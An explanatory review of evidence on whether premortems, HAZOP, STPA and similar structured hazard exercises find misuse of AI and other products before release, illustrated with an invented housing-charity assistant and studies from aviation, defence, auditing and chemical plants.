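# Do structured hazard exercises before release find AI misuse that developers miss?

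## What is a structured hazard exercise, and what would count as success?

A structured hazard exercise is a session in which a team follows a set procedure to list the ways a product could lead to harm. Unlike an open discussion, it may fix the order in which the team goes through the design, the prompts it uses or the columns it has to fill in. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have long run such sessions, and some developers of AI products now try them. The aim is to find problems before release, while the design is still easy to change.

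How well structured hazard exercises work for AI is an open question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science, found only limited evidence that AI risk management practices work in the real world. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who work on complex systems. The interviewees said that organisations outside regulated industries often skip hazard analysis, partly because they expect it to take too long.

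### Hazards, accidents and misuse

A hazard is a condition or use of a system that could lead to harm. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one of the methods described below, defines the term more narrowly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. A loss can involve anything that stakeholders value, from a life to a piece of sensitive information. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the distance to the nearest city and on the wind, which the plant's engineers do not control.

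Leveson and Thomas also distinguish hazards from their causes. For example, brake failure is one cause of the hazard that a vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. One hazard can have a dozen causes, so the number of items on a list that mixes the two overstates how many hazards it covers. They advise analysts who have more than about seven to ten system-level hazards to group them.

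In an invented example, a housing charity with ten staff releases an AI assistant for tenants, built on a large developer's commercial model. The assistant answers tenants' questions, reads letters they upload and can send emails to landlords. Nobody at the charity works on safety full time. This is a small deployment, meaning an AI product from a team of roughly two to twenty people, usually built on another company's model and without dedicated safety staff.

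Suppose the assistant misreads the date on an eviction notice and tells a tenant that she has 28 days left when she has 14. That is an accident, because nobody intended the harm. Now suppose a man is trying to find a former partner who has moved away. He poses as her, uploads an old letter addressed to her, and has the assistant email her landlord to ask for a copy of the new tenancy agreement, with the reply to go to his own address. This is a misuse path, a sequence of steps by which someone uses a system, against its intended purpose, to cause harm. Every component worked correctly, so a team that searched only for malfunctions could miss it.

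This term is easy to confuse with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. That definition does not require bad intent, so it might cover a tenant who asks the housing assistant about her immigration status, even though she follows no misuse path. The Act bases the intended purpose on the provider's instructions, promotional material and technical documentation, and a small team may have written very little of these.

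### The methods, and how they differ from red teaming

In a premortem, team members assume their plan has already failed and write down why. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team applies fixed guide words such as "no", "more" or "other than" to each part of a design to find harmful deviations. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists how each part can fail and what follows, usually with scores. Threat modelling means listing how an attacker could abuse a system, usually from a diagram of its parts and data flows.

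System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses a team wants to prevent. The team draws the system as a set of control loops and looks for control actions that would be unsafe if given, withheld or mistimed. It then works out how each unsafe action could happen. At the charity, "send an email to the landlord" is a control action, and it is unsafe when the person asking is not the tenant.

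All of these differ from red teaming, in which people or automated tools attack a working system to find its weaknesses. A hazard exercise needs only a description of the product, so it can take place before anyone has written code. It produces a list of possible problems, whereas red teaming demonstrates actual ones. The two methods complement each other. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) places premortems before development begins and treats red teaming as one part of a larger effort. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), teams that attack ordinary computer networks first model the goals, resources and techniques of particular attackers and then imitate them, whereas AI red teams often neglect that step.

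Red teaming can confirm a listed hazard, but it is a poor way to show that a product is safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources.

### The ladder of outcomes

Studies of hazard exercises use "success" to mean quite different things. The table lists six of these meanings, from the easiest to show to the most important.

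| Outcome | What a researcher measures | At the housing charity |
|---|---|---|
| More items listed | The length of the list | The exercise yields 18 items; an open discussion yielded 11 |
| Items rated better by judges | Experts' scores for plausibility or severity | Housing lawyers score the items as more serious |
| Items matching a reference list | The share of a list drawn up separately | Staff find five of eight flaws that a tester had planted |
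| Items matching later incidents | Overlap with events after release | A complaint six months later follows a path on the list |
| A changed design | The product before and after the exercise | The assistant now emails only addresses that a caseworker has confirmed |
| Less harm | Harm compared with similar products | Fewer tenants suffer through the assistant |

Success at one level does not establish success at the next. The length of an analysis is the weakest evidence, because it depends heavily on who does the analysis and on the form they fill in. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) had language models from five vendors apply the same method, STPA, to hardware systems, and their average thoroughness differed more than threefold. The paper also includes an analysis that its own tool made of itself. A fixed program generated 156 slots, one for every combination of controller, action and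 type of unsafe action, and the analysis marked none of them as not applicable. A count of 156 unsafe actions from such a template mostly reflects the template's size.

Judges can screen out nonsense, but they usually read a description without trying the steps. They may give a high score to a vivid misuse path that the charity's mail server would block, and a low score to a dull item about a misread date that later causes someone to lose their home.

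A reference list looks more reliable, though that largely depends on where it came from. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) split 21 students into three groups to analyse the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used STPA on one system, FMEA on another and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a known failure to its causes, on the third. The students listed software safety requirements, meaning what the software must do to avoid harm. STPA had the highest average "recall", at 0.443, compared with 0.326 for FMEA and 0.231 for fault trees.

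The denominator in that experiment was everything the students reported with all three techniques, so a requirement that every group missed could not lower anyone's score. The three averages also add up to exactly 1, which happens when no item counts for more than one technique, or when the total includes duplicates each time they occur. Three groups analysing the same brake would probably agree on something, so the figures look more like shares of the combined output than like recall. If so, the experiment shows that STPA produced longer lists. STPA also took longer, with an average of 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees.

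Matching items to later incidents avoids relying on what another group imagined, but the result depends on what gets recorded. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly have led to it. The same email to the wrong landlord could therefore confirm a team's prediction under one definition but not the other. The OECD's monitor also draws its cases from news coverage, so it would probably not include a misdirected email from a ten-person charity.

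An item will also look like a false alarm if the charity takes it seriously and prevents the misuse it describes, because no incident will follow.

Even a correct list changes nothing by itself. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish what an organisation does in the name of safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that these activities are primarily a performance, which may or may not prevent injury. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe how safety activities can give assurance that the facts do not warrant. A hazard exercise that produces only a spreadsheet could make a team more confident about releasing an unchanged product. A design change is better evidence of success, but it can still fail to reduce harm. For example, the charity might add a confirmation screen that every user clicks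 through.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure the quality of a hazard list. Recall is the share of real hazards that the exercise found, and precision is the share of listed hazards that are real. A misuse path is real if someone could carry out its steps on the product as released and harm could follow.

Suppose the charity's assistant has 40 real misuse paths. The staff list 18 items, and 12 of them are real.

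- Recall = 12 / 40 = 30%
- Precision = 12 / 18 = 67%

The staff have missed 28 real paths and will spend time on six that aren't real. If they carry on until they have 36 items, 16 of them real paths, recall rises to 40% but precision falls to 44%. Whether the longer list is better depends on how much work it takes to check an item and how harmful the missed paths are. Neither percentage accounts for severity, so a list could reach 30% recall and still omit the path a violent man would use to find his former partner.

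Precision is easier to measure than recall, since a tester can check the 18 items one by one. Measuring recall requires knowing the total number of real paths, 40 in this case, and outside an artificial test almost nobody knows it. There are unlimited ways to use an assistant that accepts free text, and the set of real paths changes whenever the developer updates the model. The total also depends on how finely one divides the cases. For example, impersonating a tenant to obtain an address, a rent record or a repair history could count as one path or three.

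Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population they can't count directly from the overlap between two catches. Using the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate the number of misuse paths gives too low a total, because both teams tend to find the obvious paths and miss the obscure ones. Suppose there are 40 real paths. One team finds 12, and a second finds 10, including six that the first also found. The estimate is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, half the true number.

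*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes the better test, which is to compare the hazards an analysis identified with those that occurred over the system's lifetime. Such studies are hard to carry out, so researchers often compare one method with another instead.

### What the developers would have found anyway

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA, which Leveson developed, found every causal scenario that older methods found and many more. They also write that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts did not know about. This second result would be a match with a real incident, which is high on the ladder. However, their handbook gives no figures for these evaluations and refers readers to workshop presentations. It also compares STPA with other formal methods, while a small team deciding whether to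 hold an exercise most needs a comparison with its usual alternative, which is an hour of talk or nothing.

To say that an exercise finds what developers miss, a researcher has to know what the same developers list without it. If the charity's staff had written down nine of the 12 real paths in its list before the session, the exercise would have added three and raised recall from 22.5% to 30%.

Even those three items might have been found without the procedure, because people who spend a second hour on a problem tend to think of more, whatever method they use. A fair trial would first have every team write a list unaided. It would then randomly assign some teams to the structured exercise and the rest to further open discussion of the same length, and count only the new items that prove real.

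## Do premortems find more real problems than ordinary discussion?

Premortems probably help teams find more problems than ordinary discussion, but most of the evidence comes from one experiment with about 20 teams. None of the experiments below has every element of the fair trial outlined in the last section. Several measured how confident people felt about a plan, which is not on the ladder of outcomes.

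There is little research on premortems, although the method is well known. In an MBA project, *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, Dickinson (2018) found 278,000 Google results for the premortem but described only five empirical studies published since 2007. In *The premortem*, a summary of the evidence, Collins calls the academic literature thin.

### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein introduced the method to managers in a two-page magazine article. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes these steps:

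1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
4. The leader goes round the room, starting with the project manager. Each person reads out one new reason at a time until the list is complete.
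5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why, whereas in an ordinary review it asks what might go wrong. Klein calls the premortem approach "prospective hindsight".

*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) is a position paper from EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy. EFCOG tells facilitators to forbid talking while the team writes, which can take up to 20 minutes, and to move on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. The team then works out a response to each risk together, and each member sticks three notes on the risks that worry them most. EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

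The leader's description of the failure affects what people write down. In EFCOG's script, the project is late, is far over budget and has led to lawsuits. Klein's examples are also commercial. In one, a sustainability project "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired. At the housing charity, the assistant could launch on time, cost less than planned and please most tenants, and still help a man find his former partner. A team looking for misuse would need to start from a different failure, such as "someone used the assistant to hurt a tenant".

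Klein gives two cases in which a premortem changed a plan. In the first, a team was building algorithms for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. In the second, a senior executive said that a research project had "failed" because the team had no time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting. After the premortem, the project manager revised the schedule.

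Both premortems led to a design change, but in each case someone in the room already knew about the problem. The exercise brought out knowledge that people had kept to themselves, which is useful but different from finding a hazard that nobody on the team had thought of. An anonymous comment box might have worked as well. Klein also chose the cases himself and does not say how many premortems produced nothing.

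### Where the 30% figure comes from

The most widely repeated claim about premortems comes from Klein's article. He writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and credits the finding to research that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989.

Mitchell and her colleagues varied the time frame of an event and how certain it was, and asked people to explain it. According to Collins, people who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality or whether they were correct. The word "correctly" is therefore Klein's addition, and it moves the result from the lowest level of the ladder to a much higher one.

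The 1989 result doesn't show whether the extra items are real problems, which matters for a team with limited time. With 30% more items, the housing charity's list of 18, 12 of them real, would grow to about 23. If the extra items were as likely to be real as the first 18, about 15 of the 23 would be real and recall would rise from 30% to 38%. If none of the extra items were real, recall would stay at 30% and precision would fall from 67% to 52%.

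Later publications repeat the figure with further changes. EFCOG's paper states that studies found an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks, and refers facilitators to Klein's article. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops the word "correctly" but still presents the 30% as a gain in the ability to identify reasons. Developers of machine learning products who follow that guide could easily mistake a count of reasons for evidence about accuracy.

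Even the gain in quantity depends on what the premortem is compared with. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared it with a worst-case exercise, in which people look for reasons a plan could go badly but don't assume, as they would in Klein's premortem, that it already has. In one experiment, 72 people each evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions people gave. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, some alone and some in groups, and those who used the premortem gave more reasons.

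The difference may be due to how well people knew the plan. People who have just made a plan know its weak points and can list them however they are asked, whereas people who are new to it may need more prompting. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in the task and in whether people worked in groups. In both experiments, the kinds of reasons people gave depended on the method. A team might therefore find a wider range of problems by using both methods than by using either for twice as long, although neither experiment tested that.

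### Confidence in a plan

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu outbreak. One group did a premortem. Other groups listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or wrote a critique, and a control group did none of these. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as the pros-and-cons and cons-only lists did. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

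Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. The researchers could not check whether the students were, because nobody carried out the plan and there was no outcome to compare with their confidence. Telling people that a plan has failed may also lower their confidence even if they think of no good reason for the failure.

The recovery in confidence is harder to interpret. It was justified if the students' solutions would have fixed the plan, but otherwise the exercise gave them the kind of false assurance that Rae and Alexander describe.

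*Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports two smaller experiments. Students read an email in which their university's IT department warned of a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely the plan was to succeed and how well they understood it. In the first experiment, with 53 students, one group imagined that the plan had failed completely (a "premortem"), a second imagined that it had succeeded completely (a "promortem") and a third, the control group, did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the premortem group, with a large standardised effect (d = 0.81), and only that group differed from the control group.

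The second experiment compared students who did a premortem alone with students who did one in a group. Among the 43 participants, the researchers found no significant difference in confidence or understanding. The poster's statistics for confidence contain an error, because F(1, 42) = 0.85 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.36, not the reported 0.772. The F value was probably meant to be 0.085, which would fit the reported p-value. Neither p-value is close to significance. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, so it does not establish that working alone is as good as working in a group.

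Keysor and colleagues conclude that a small procedural difference led to better idea generation, but their poster contains no data on ideas, and they list reasons and solutions as subjects for future studies. They could have tested their conclusion directly by counting how many students in each group noticed two obvious ways for the plan to fail. The email reads much like a phishing message, so students might delete it as a scam, and criminals might copy it to steal passwords.

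### Risks that outside judges could check

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with professionals. In *How to catch a black swan*, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, who Dickinson says came from government and the defence industry. The researchers randomly assigned them to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes to it. The plan, based on a historical case, was to upgrade a torpedo that exploded on contact by adding a fuse that would set it off near its target.

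A panel of senior faculty members then scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each change to the plan for creativity and usefulness. An item counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both. The panel also checked which risks matched the historical case's "black swans", hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic events that the original planners had missed. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks, proposed better changes and were better at finding the black swans.

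This design avoids several weaknesses of the other studies. Both groups worked for the same length of time, so extra time cannot explain the result. The judges did not know which method each group had used, and the match with a real case meant that the outcome did not depend entirely on their opinions. The design comes close to the fourth level of the ladder, where items match later incidents, but here the incidents had already happened when the researchers wrote the task.

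The experiment had 101 participants, but each team produced one set of risks, so the natural unit for comparison is the team, and there were far fewer of those. Dickinson reports that 51 people used the premortem and 50 used brainstorming. With four to six people per team, that makes nine to 12 teams on each side, or 18 to 24 in total. Suppose there were ten on each side, and seven premortem teams found a particular black swan compared with two brainstorming teams. Even a difference this large would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.07). An experiment of this size can detect a large effect, but it can estimate the size of that effect only very roughly.

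The number of tests matters as well. In the abstract of *How to Catch a Black Swan*, his dissertation on this research, Gallop (2018) writes that the premortem was superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", but he does not give the total. If there were ten independent tests and the premortem made no difference, three or more would favour one of the methods by chance about once in 90 experiments, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the tests were not independent, because the same teams produced all the data. It would also help to know where the premortem showed no advantage. The researchers observed how team members built on and criticised each other's ideas, and surveyed them about how well they had worked together. Collins's three positive results all concern the risks and changes that the teams wrote down. If those are Gallop's three successful tests, the premortem improved what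 the teams produced but did not clearly improve how they collaborated.

It is also unclear which part of the premortem helped. In Klein's procedure, people write alone before anyone speaks, while people in a traditional brainstorming session usually call out ideas as they occur to them. Keysor and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer unique ideas than people who brainstormed alone. If Gallop's premortem teams followed Klein's steps, some of their advantage could have come from writing alone, which teams can do without imagining a failure.

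Research on auditors points the same way. *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009) studied 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms as they looked for ways a client's accounts could contain fraud. Dickinson reports that the premortem outperformed brainstorming in the number and quality of the risks. This is relevant to misuse because fraud is deliberate, so the auditors had to imagine someone abusing a system that otherwise worked. But two of the same researchers later found that auditors improve with better instructions alone. In *The effect of brainstorming guidelines on individual auditors' identification of potential frauds* (Chen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018), auditors who received extended brainstorming guidelines, taken from the training of facilitators, before their team meeting identified more potential frauds, and the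 quality of what they identified was higher.

So a premortem may improve more on a poorly run discussion than on a well-run one. Gallop's experiment would have been more informative with a third group that silently wrote down answers to the ordinary question of what might go wrong.

### A record from nuclear waste projects

EFCOG's paper has the largest collection of premortems from real work. It covers 39 sessions over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, where contractors treat liquid nuclear waste for the Department of Energy. The teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, with a range of 11 to 60. A typical session lasted about three hours. EFCOG concludes that premortems bring out risks "far more efficiently than other techniques", but it gives no figures for those other techniques, and counting risks per hour measures only how many risks a team listed, not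 how many were real.

The projects' risk registers, which list the risks that managers formally track, provide a more useful figure. Of the 425 risks listed, 313 (74%) came from premortems. The other 112 came from later reviews, in which staff went through each project activity using guide lists and standard risk topics.

The premortem always came first, so it was credited with every obvious risk, and the later review was credited only with what remained. If the teams had reversed the order, the activity review might have scored 74%. The registers also omit risks that both methods missed, a problem shared by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment, so the 74% does not measure recall. An entry shows only that managers thought a risk was worth tracking, and EFCOG does not compare the entries with what later went wrong.

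A team that relies on a premortem alone may list many risks that aren't worth recording separately. EFCOG graded the risks for 19 projects, and premortems on projects produced 34 risks on average, which would be about 650 across 19 projects. If the 313 entries come from those same projects, roughly half of the risks the teams listed never reached a register. Some were probably duplicates that managers merged, and others may have been too trivial to keep.

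The second warning is that the later reviews also found serious risks. EFCOG's charts put 19% of the risks from each source in the two most serious grades. At that rate, the activity reviews added about 21 serious risks that the premortems had missed. However, the percentages for the two sources are identical in all four grades, which is surprising for samples of 313 and 112, so one chart may be an accidental copy of the other. Even so, EFCOG recommends that teams never use a premortem as their only risk assessment.

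Other practitioners report good experiences but don't compare premortems with anything else. In an Atlantic Council article, one co-author recalls a couple of dozen reviews of US military concepts in which the reviewers always learned something new from the premortem. The extra hour spent on the premortem could be enough to explain that.

### Whether people act on what they find

The best evidence that a premortem can improve results comes from *Premortem light*, a 2016 presentation about 48 students in the US Army's officer training programme at Michigan Technological University. The students attempted six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of its challenges and evaluated the plan in its usual way for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made significantly fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they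 took no longer overall.

This experiment measured errors in the field, which are an actual outcome and so a higher level of evidence than a count of risks. It also compared each team with itself, so differences in ability between teams don't affect the result. Its main limitation is that the tasks bear little resemblance to releasing a product. The teams carried out each plan straight away and could see at once whether it worked. They faced obstacles rather than people trying to exploit them. The cadets may also have taken the planning more seriously because the method was new, in which case another new method might have worked just as well.

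*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports the largest set of experiments, and its results are less encouraging. The three preregistered studies and a pilot included 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs (937 people), made fantasy football predictions (708), set themselves a health goal (615) or estimated how many anagrams they would solve (85). Some did a premortem, in which they imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Everyone could then act to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

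The premortem reduced confidence, particularly compared with imagining success. But it also led people to more often blame factors outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. The groups did not differ in whether they took action. Gandhi and colleagues (2022) later published the work in the proceedings of the Academy of Management.

The shift in blame could be a problem for a product team. The charity's staff might write that the model's developer changed something, that tenants didn't trust AI or that funding ran out. All of these could be true, but none of them leads to a safer design. However, a team can sometimes guard against an external cause. The charity cannot control a man who wants to find his former partner, but it can stop the assistant from emailing anyone without a caseworker's approval. For each external cause, a facilitator can ask what the team could have done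 about it.

Gandhi's participants also differed from the teams in Klein's procedure in that they worked alone on personal predictions, needed only two reasons and had no project manager to revise a plan. In Gallop's experiment, teams were explicitly asked for changes, and the premortem teams proposed better ones. Dickinson also cites a 2017 study by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford of 187 undergraduates in six classes, in which teams that held premortems acted early to improve their results. The most likely explanation for the contrast is that a premortem leads to action when someone is responsible for turning reasons into changes. No experiment cited here has tested this by varying only that step.

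### Certainty and permission to dissent

Researchers offer two main explanations for why premortems might work. The first is that people think differently when they treat failure as certain. If they are told that a plan has already failed, they have to explain why and can't answer that failure is unlikely. The second is that people often see problems but stay quiet because criticism looks disloyal or because they assume that others know better. In a premortem, finding fault is the task, so it carries less risk.

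The 1989 research supports the first explanation, at least for the number of reasons. But the effect of certainty on confidence depends on the imagined outcome. Keysor's promortem group imagined complete success as a certainty, and its confidence did not differ significantly from the control group's. Veinott and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in confidence to the combination of certainty and a focus on reasons for failure.

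The evidence that premortems help by giving people permission to dissent is mostly anecdotal. Klein's silent team member is one example. McDermott (2023) gives another from a class that Klein taught on the premortem. Klein let the participants study the workshop's agenda and asked for questions or comments about the plan, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but kept quiet, and only later realised that the question had been part of the lesson. Gallop and colleagues also credit the premortem's success partly to the room it makes for differing views within a team.

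The two explanations predict different results. If premortems work because they treat failure as certain, they should help someone who is alone, and a language model given the same prompt might benefit too. If they work because they give people permission to voice doubts, they should help most in groups where people have something to lose by speaking. Keysor's second experiment found no difference between individuals and groups, but this is weak evidence for the certainty explanation because the participants were students judging an invented email from their IT department. None of them had written the plan or had a career that depended on it, so there was little pressure to stay silent.

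A better test would privately tell one member of each team about a flaw in the leader's work. Some teams would hold a premortem, while others would write anonymous notes about what might go wrong. If the teams writing notes reported the flaw just as often, a team could get the social benefit of a premortem without imagining a failure. Klein's procedure protects people only partly, because they write their reasons privately but then read them aloud in front of the project manager.

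## What has HAZOP caught and missed in industry?

A HAZOP team works through the whole design part by part with the same guide words, whereas people in a premortem write down whatever comes to mind. Experienced teams probably find most of the major accident scenarios in a chemical plant this way, but the evidence is weaker than might be expected after sixty years of use. Much of it comes from consultants who sell such studies or from people who promote rival methods. None of the studies below compares HAZOP with what a plant's designers would have found without it.

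### The procedure

*PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025) traces HAZOP to 1963, when three people at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries met regularly for several months to analyse the design of a new phenol plant. Its use grew rapidly after 1992, when the US workplace safety regulator issued a standard requiring plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to carry out a "process hazard analysis". Companies can choose among several methods, and most choose HAZOP.

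The team usually works as follows:

1. The leader divides the plant's drawings into nodes, sections small enough to discuss at once, such as a tank and the pipe that feeds it.
2. The team states the node's intended function.
3. The team combines a guide word with a parameter such as flow, pressure or temperature to form a deviation. "More" and "flow" make "more flow".
4. The team lists possible causes of the deviation and what each would lead to if nothing stopped it.
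5. The team lists the safeguards already in the design and records an action if they seem inadequate.
6. After covering every deviation in this way, the team moves on to the next node.

In an invented example, the node is a solvent tank that holds 50 cubic metres. Solvent flows in and out at 10 cubic metres an hour, and a controller reads a level gauge and adjusts the feed valve to keep 30 cubic metres in the tank. The team considers "more flow" into the tank and records two rows:

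| Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed valve sticks open and inflow rises to 30 m³ an hour | The tank gains 20 m³ an hour and overflows after one hour; the solvent could catch fire | An alarm at 40 m³ leaves the operator 30 minutes to stop the pump | Check that the operator can reach the pump in time |
| The level gauge sticks at a low reading, so the controller opens the valve fully | The same overflow | None, because the alarm relies on the same gauge and stays silent | Fit a separate high-level switch that stops the pump |

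An engineer who asked only whether the tank could overflow might answer that the alarm protects against that. The team finds the flaw because it has to check the alarm against each cause of overflow separately.

The deviations "high level" and "less flow" out of the tank would also lead the team to the same overflow. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues point out in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that this repetition gives a team a second chance to spot each scenario, but also makes the meetings tedious.

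HAZOP studies take many person-hours. Turner (2018), in *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops*, describes a study for an offshore oil project that 12 people attended full time for eight days and another 15 attended part-time. They covered 71 drawings in 24 nodes and made 46 recommendations. The full-time members alone spent about 700 hours, or about 15 hours per recommendation.

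A HAZOP recommendation may not lead to a design change. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators for the UK's Health and Safety Executive and found that most encouraged their teams to recommend investigations and checks. The teams only sometimes proposed alterations. The first action in the table above, for example, is to check whether the operator has enough time, and if so, the tank stays as it is.

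### What accident reviews show

*Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) used accident investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board to check whether earlier hazard analyses had included the accident scenarios. It concluded that companies were misapplying the techniques and leaving hazards undetected or unappreciated. According to MacGregor's *Results Matter*, the paper covered 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008, in which 39 people died and 282 were injured. Several incidents had more than one contributing failure, and the most common was that the hazard analysis had not identified a credible cause.

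Kaszniak's review does not show that HAZOP misses most hazards, mainly because a sample of accidents leaves out the scenarios that a team found and the plant then prevented. The review also covers hazard analyses of every kind, and the board chooses which accidents to investigate.

Suppose a plant has 100 equally likely accident scenarios. A HAZOP team finds 95 of them, and the resulting safeguards make each one 50 times less likely. Together, those 95 now carry as much risk as 1.9 of the original scenarios, while the risk from the five missed scenarios is unchanged. About 72% of accidents (5 out of 6.9) would come from the missed scenarios, even though the team's recall was 95%.

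The reverse claim has a similar weakness. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, says that when a study meets its quality conditions, the accidents that later happen are already in the report. If so, the study identified the accident but the plant still had it, which on the ladder of outcomes counts as matching a later incident, not as reducing harm.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson, who developed the rival method STPA, describes a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a qualified team ran a HAZOP on the system that removes carbon dioxide and recorded 436 actions. Independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing cause, which none of the 436 actions covered, was that the design did not shut a seal gas supply valve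 when the methanator, one of the reactors, tripped.

The number of actions therefore didn't show whether the team had found the scenario that mattered. But one missed scenario is weak evidence about recall, because nobody knows how many fires the team's actions prevented.

A sounder approach is to collect incidents first and then test the methods against all of them. Suokas and Pyy, in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, evaluated HAZOP and three other methods using 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank. An incident that every method misses still counts as a miss for each of them in this design, unlike in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's student experiment.

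### Several teams, one plant

If two competent teams study the same plant and produce different lists of hazards, at least one list is incomplete. European researchers ran two large exercises to compare teams in this way. In the first, from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams analysed the same installation. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' final risk estimates differed greatly, but that the organisers could not analyse the reasons in enough detail.

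The ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, set out to do that. Seven teams from research institutes, a regulator, a university and a consultancy analysed the same ammonia store. The site had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a truck loading station. All the teams received the same documents, had the same opportunity to visit the site and could ask the staff questions.

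Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report that all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events, although their scenarios differed substantially in detail. This is encouraging, but it is not a measure of HAZOP's recall, for several reasons:

- The teams chose their own methods and usually combined several. Some used HAZOP, while others used national checklists or the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a faster workshop method that asks "what if" questions about a whole system.
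- The organisers compared the teams with one another and not with a record of accidents, so an event that all seven missed would not show up.
- The plant stored one well-known chemical. The worst events, such as a burst tank or a broken loading arm, are fairly obvious to a specialist.
- The project left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors.

Lauridsen and colleagues say in a footnote that the agreement concerned the scenarios that mattered most for calculating risk to the surrounding area. They warn that applying it to accident prevention would be misleading, because the techniques differ greatly in their ability to identify hazards and ways to prevent them.

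The teams agreed much less about how likely the events were. Their estimates for a rupture or disconnection of the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks ranged from about once in 500 years to about once in seven million years, a 14,000-fold difference. The six teams that estimated probabilities all ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely of the shared scenarios. The seventh team, which counted the barriers that would have to fail, ranked it among the most likely. Expert teams can therefore identify the same hazard and still disagree about whether it deserves attention.

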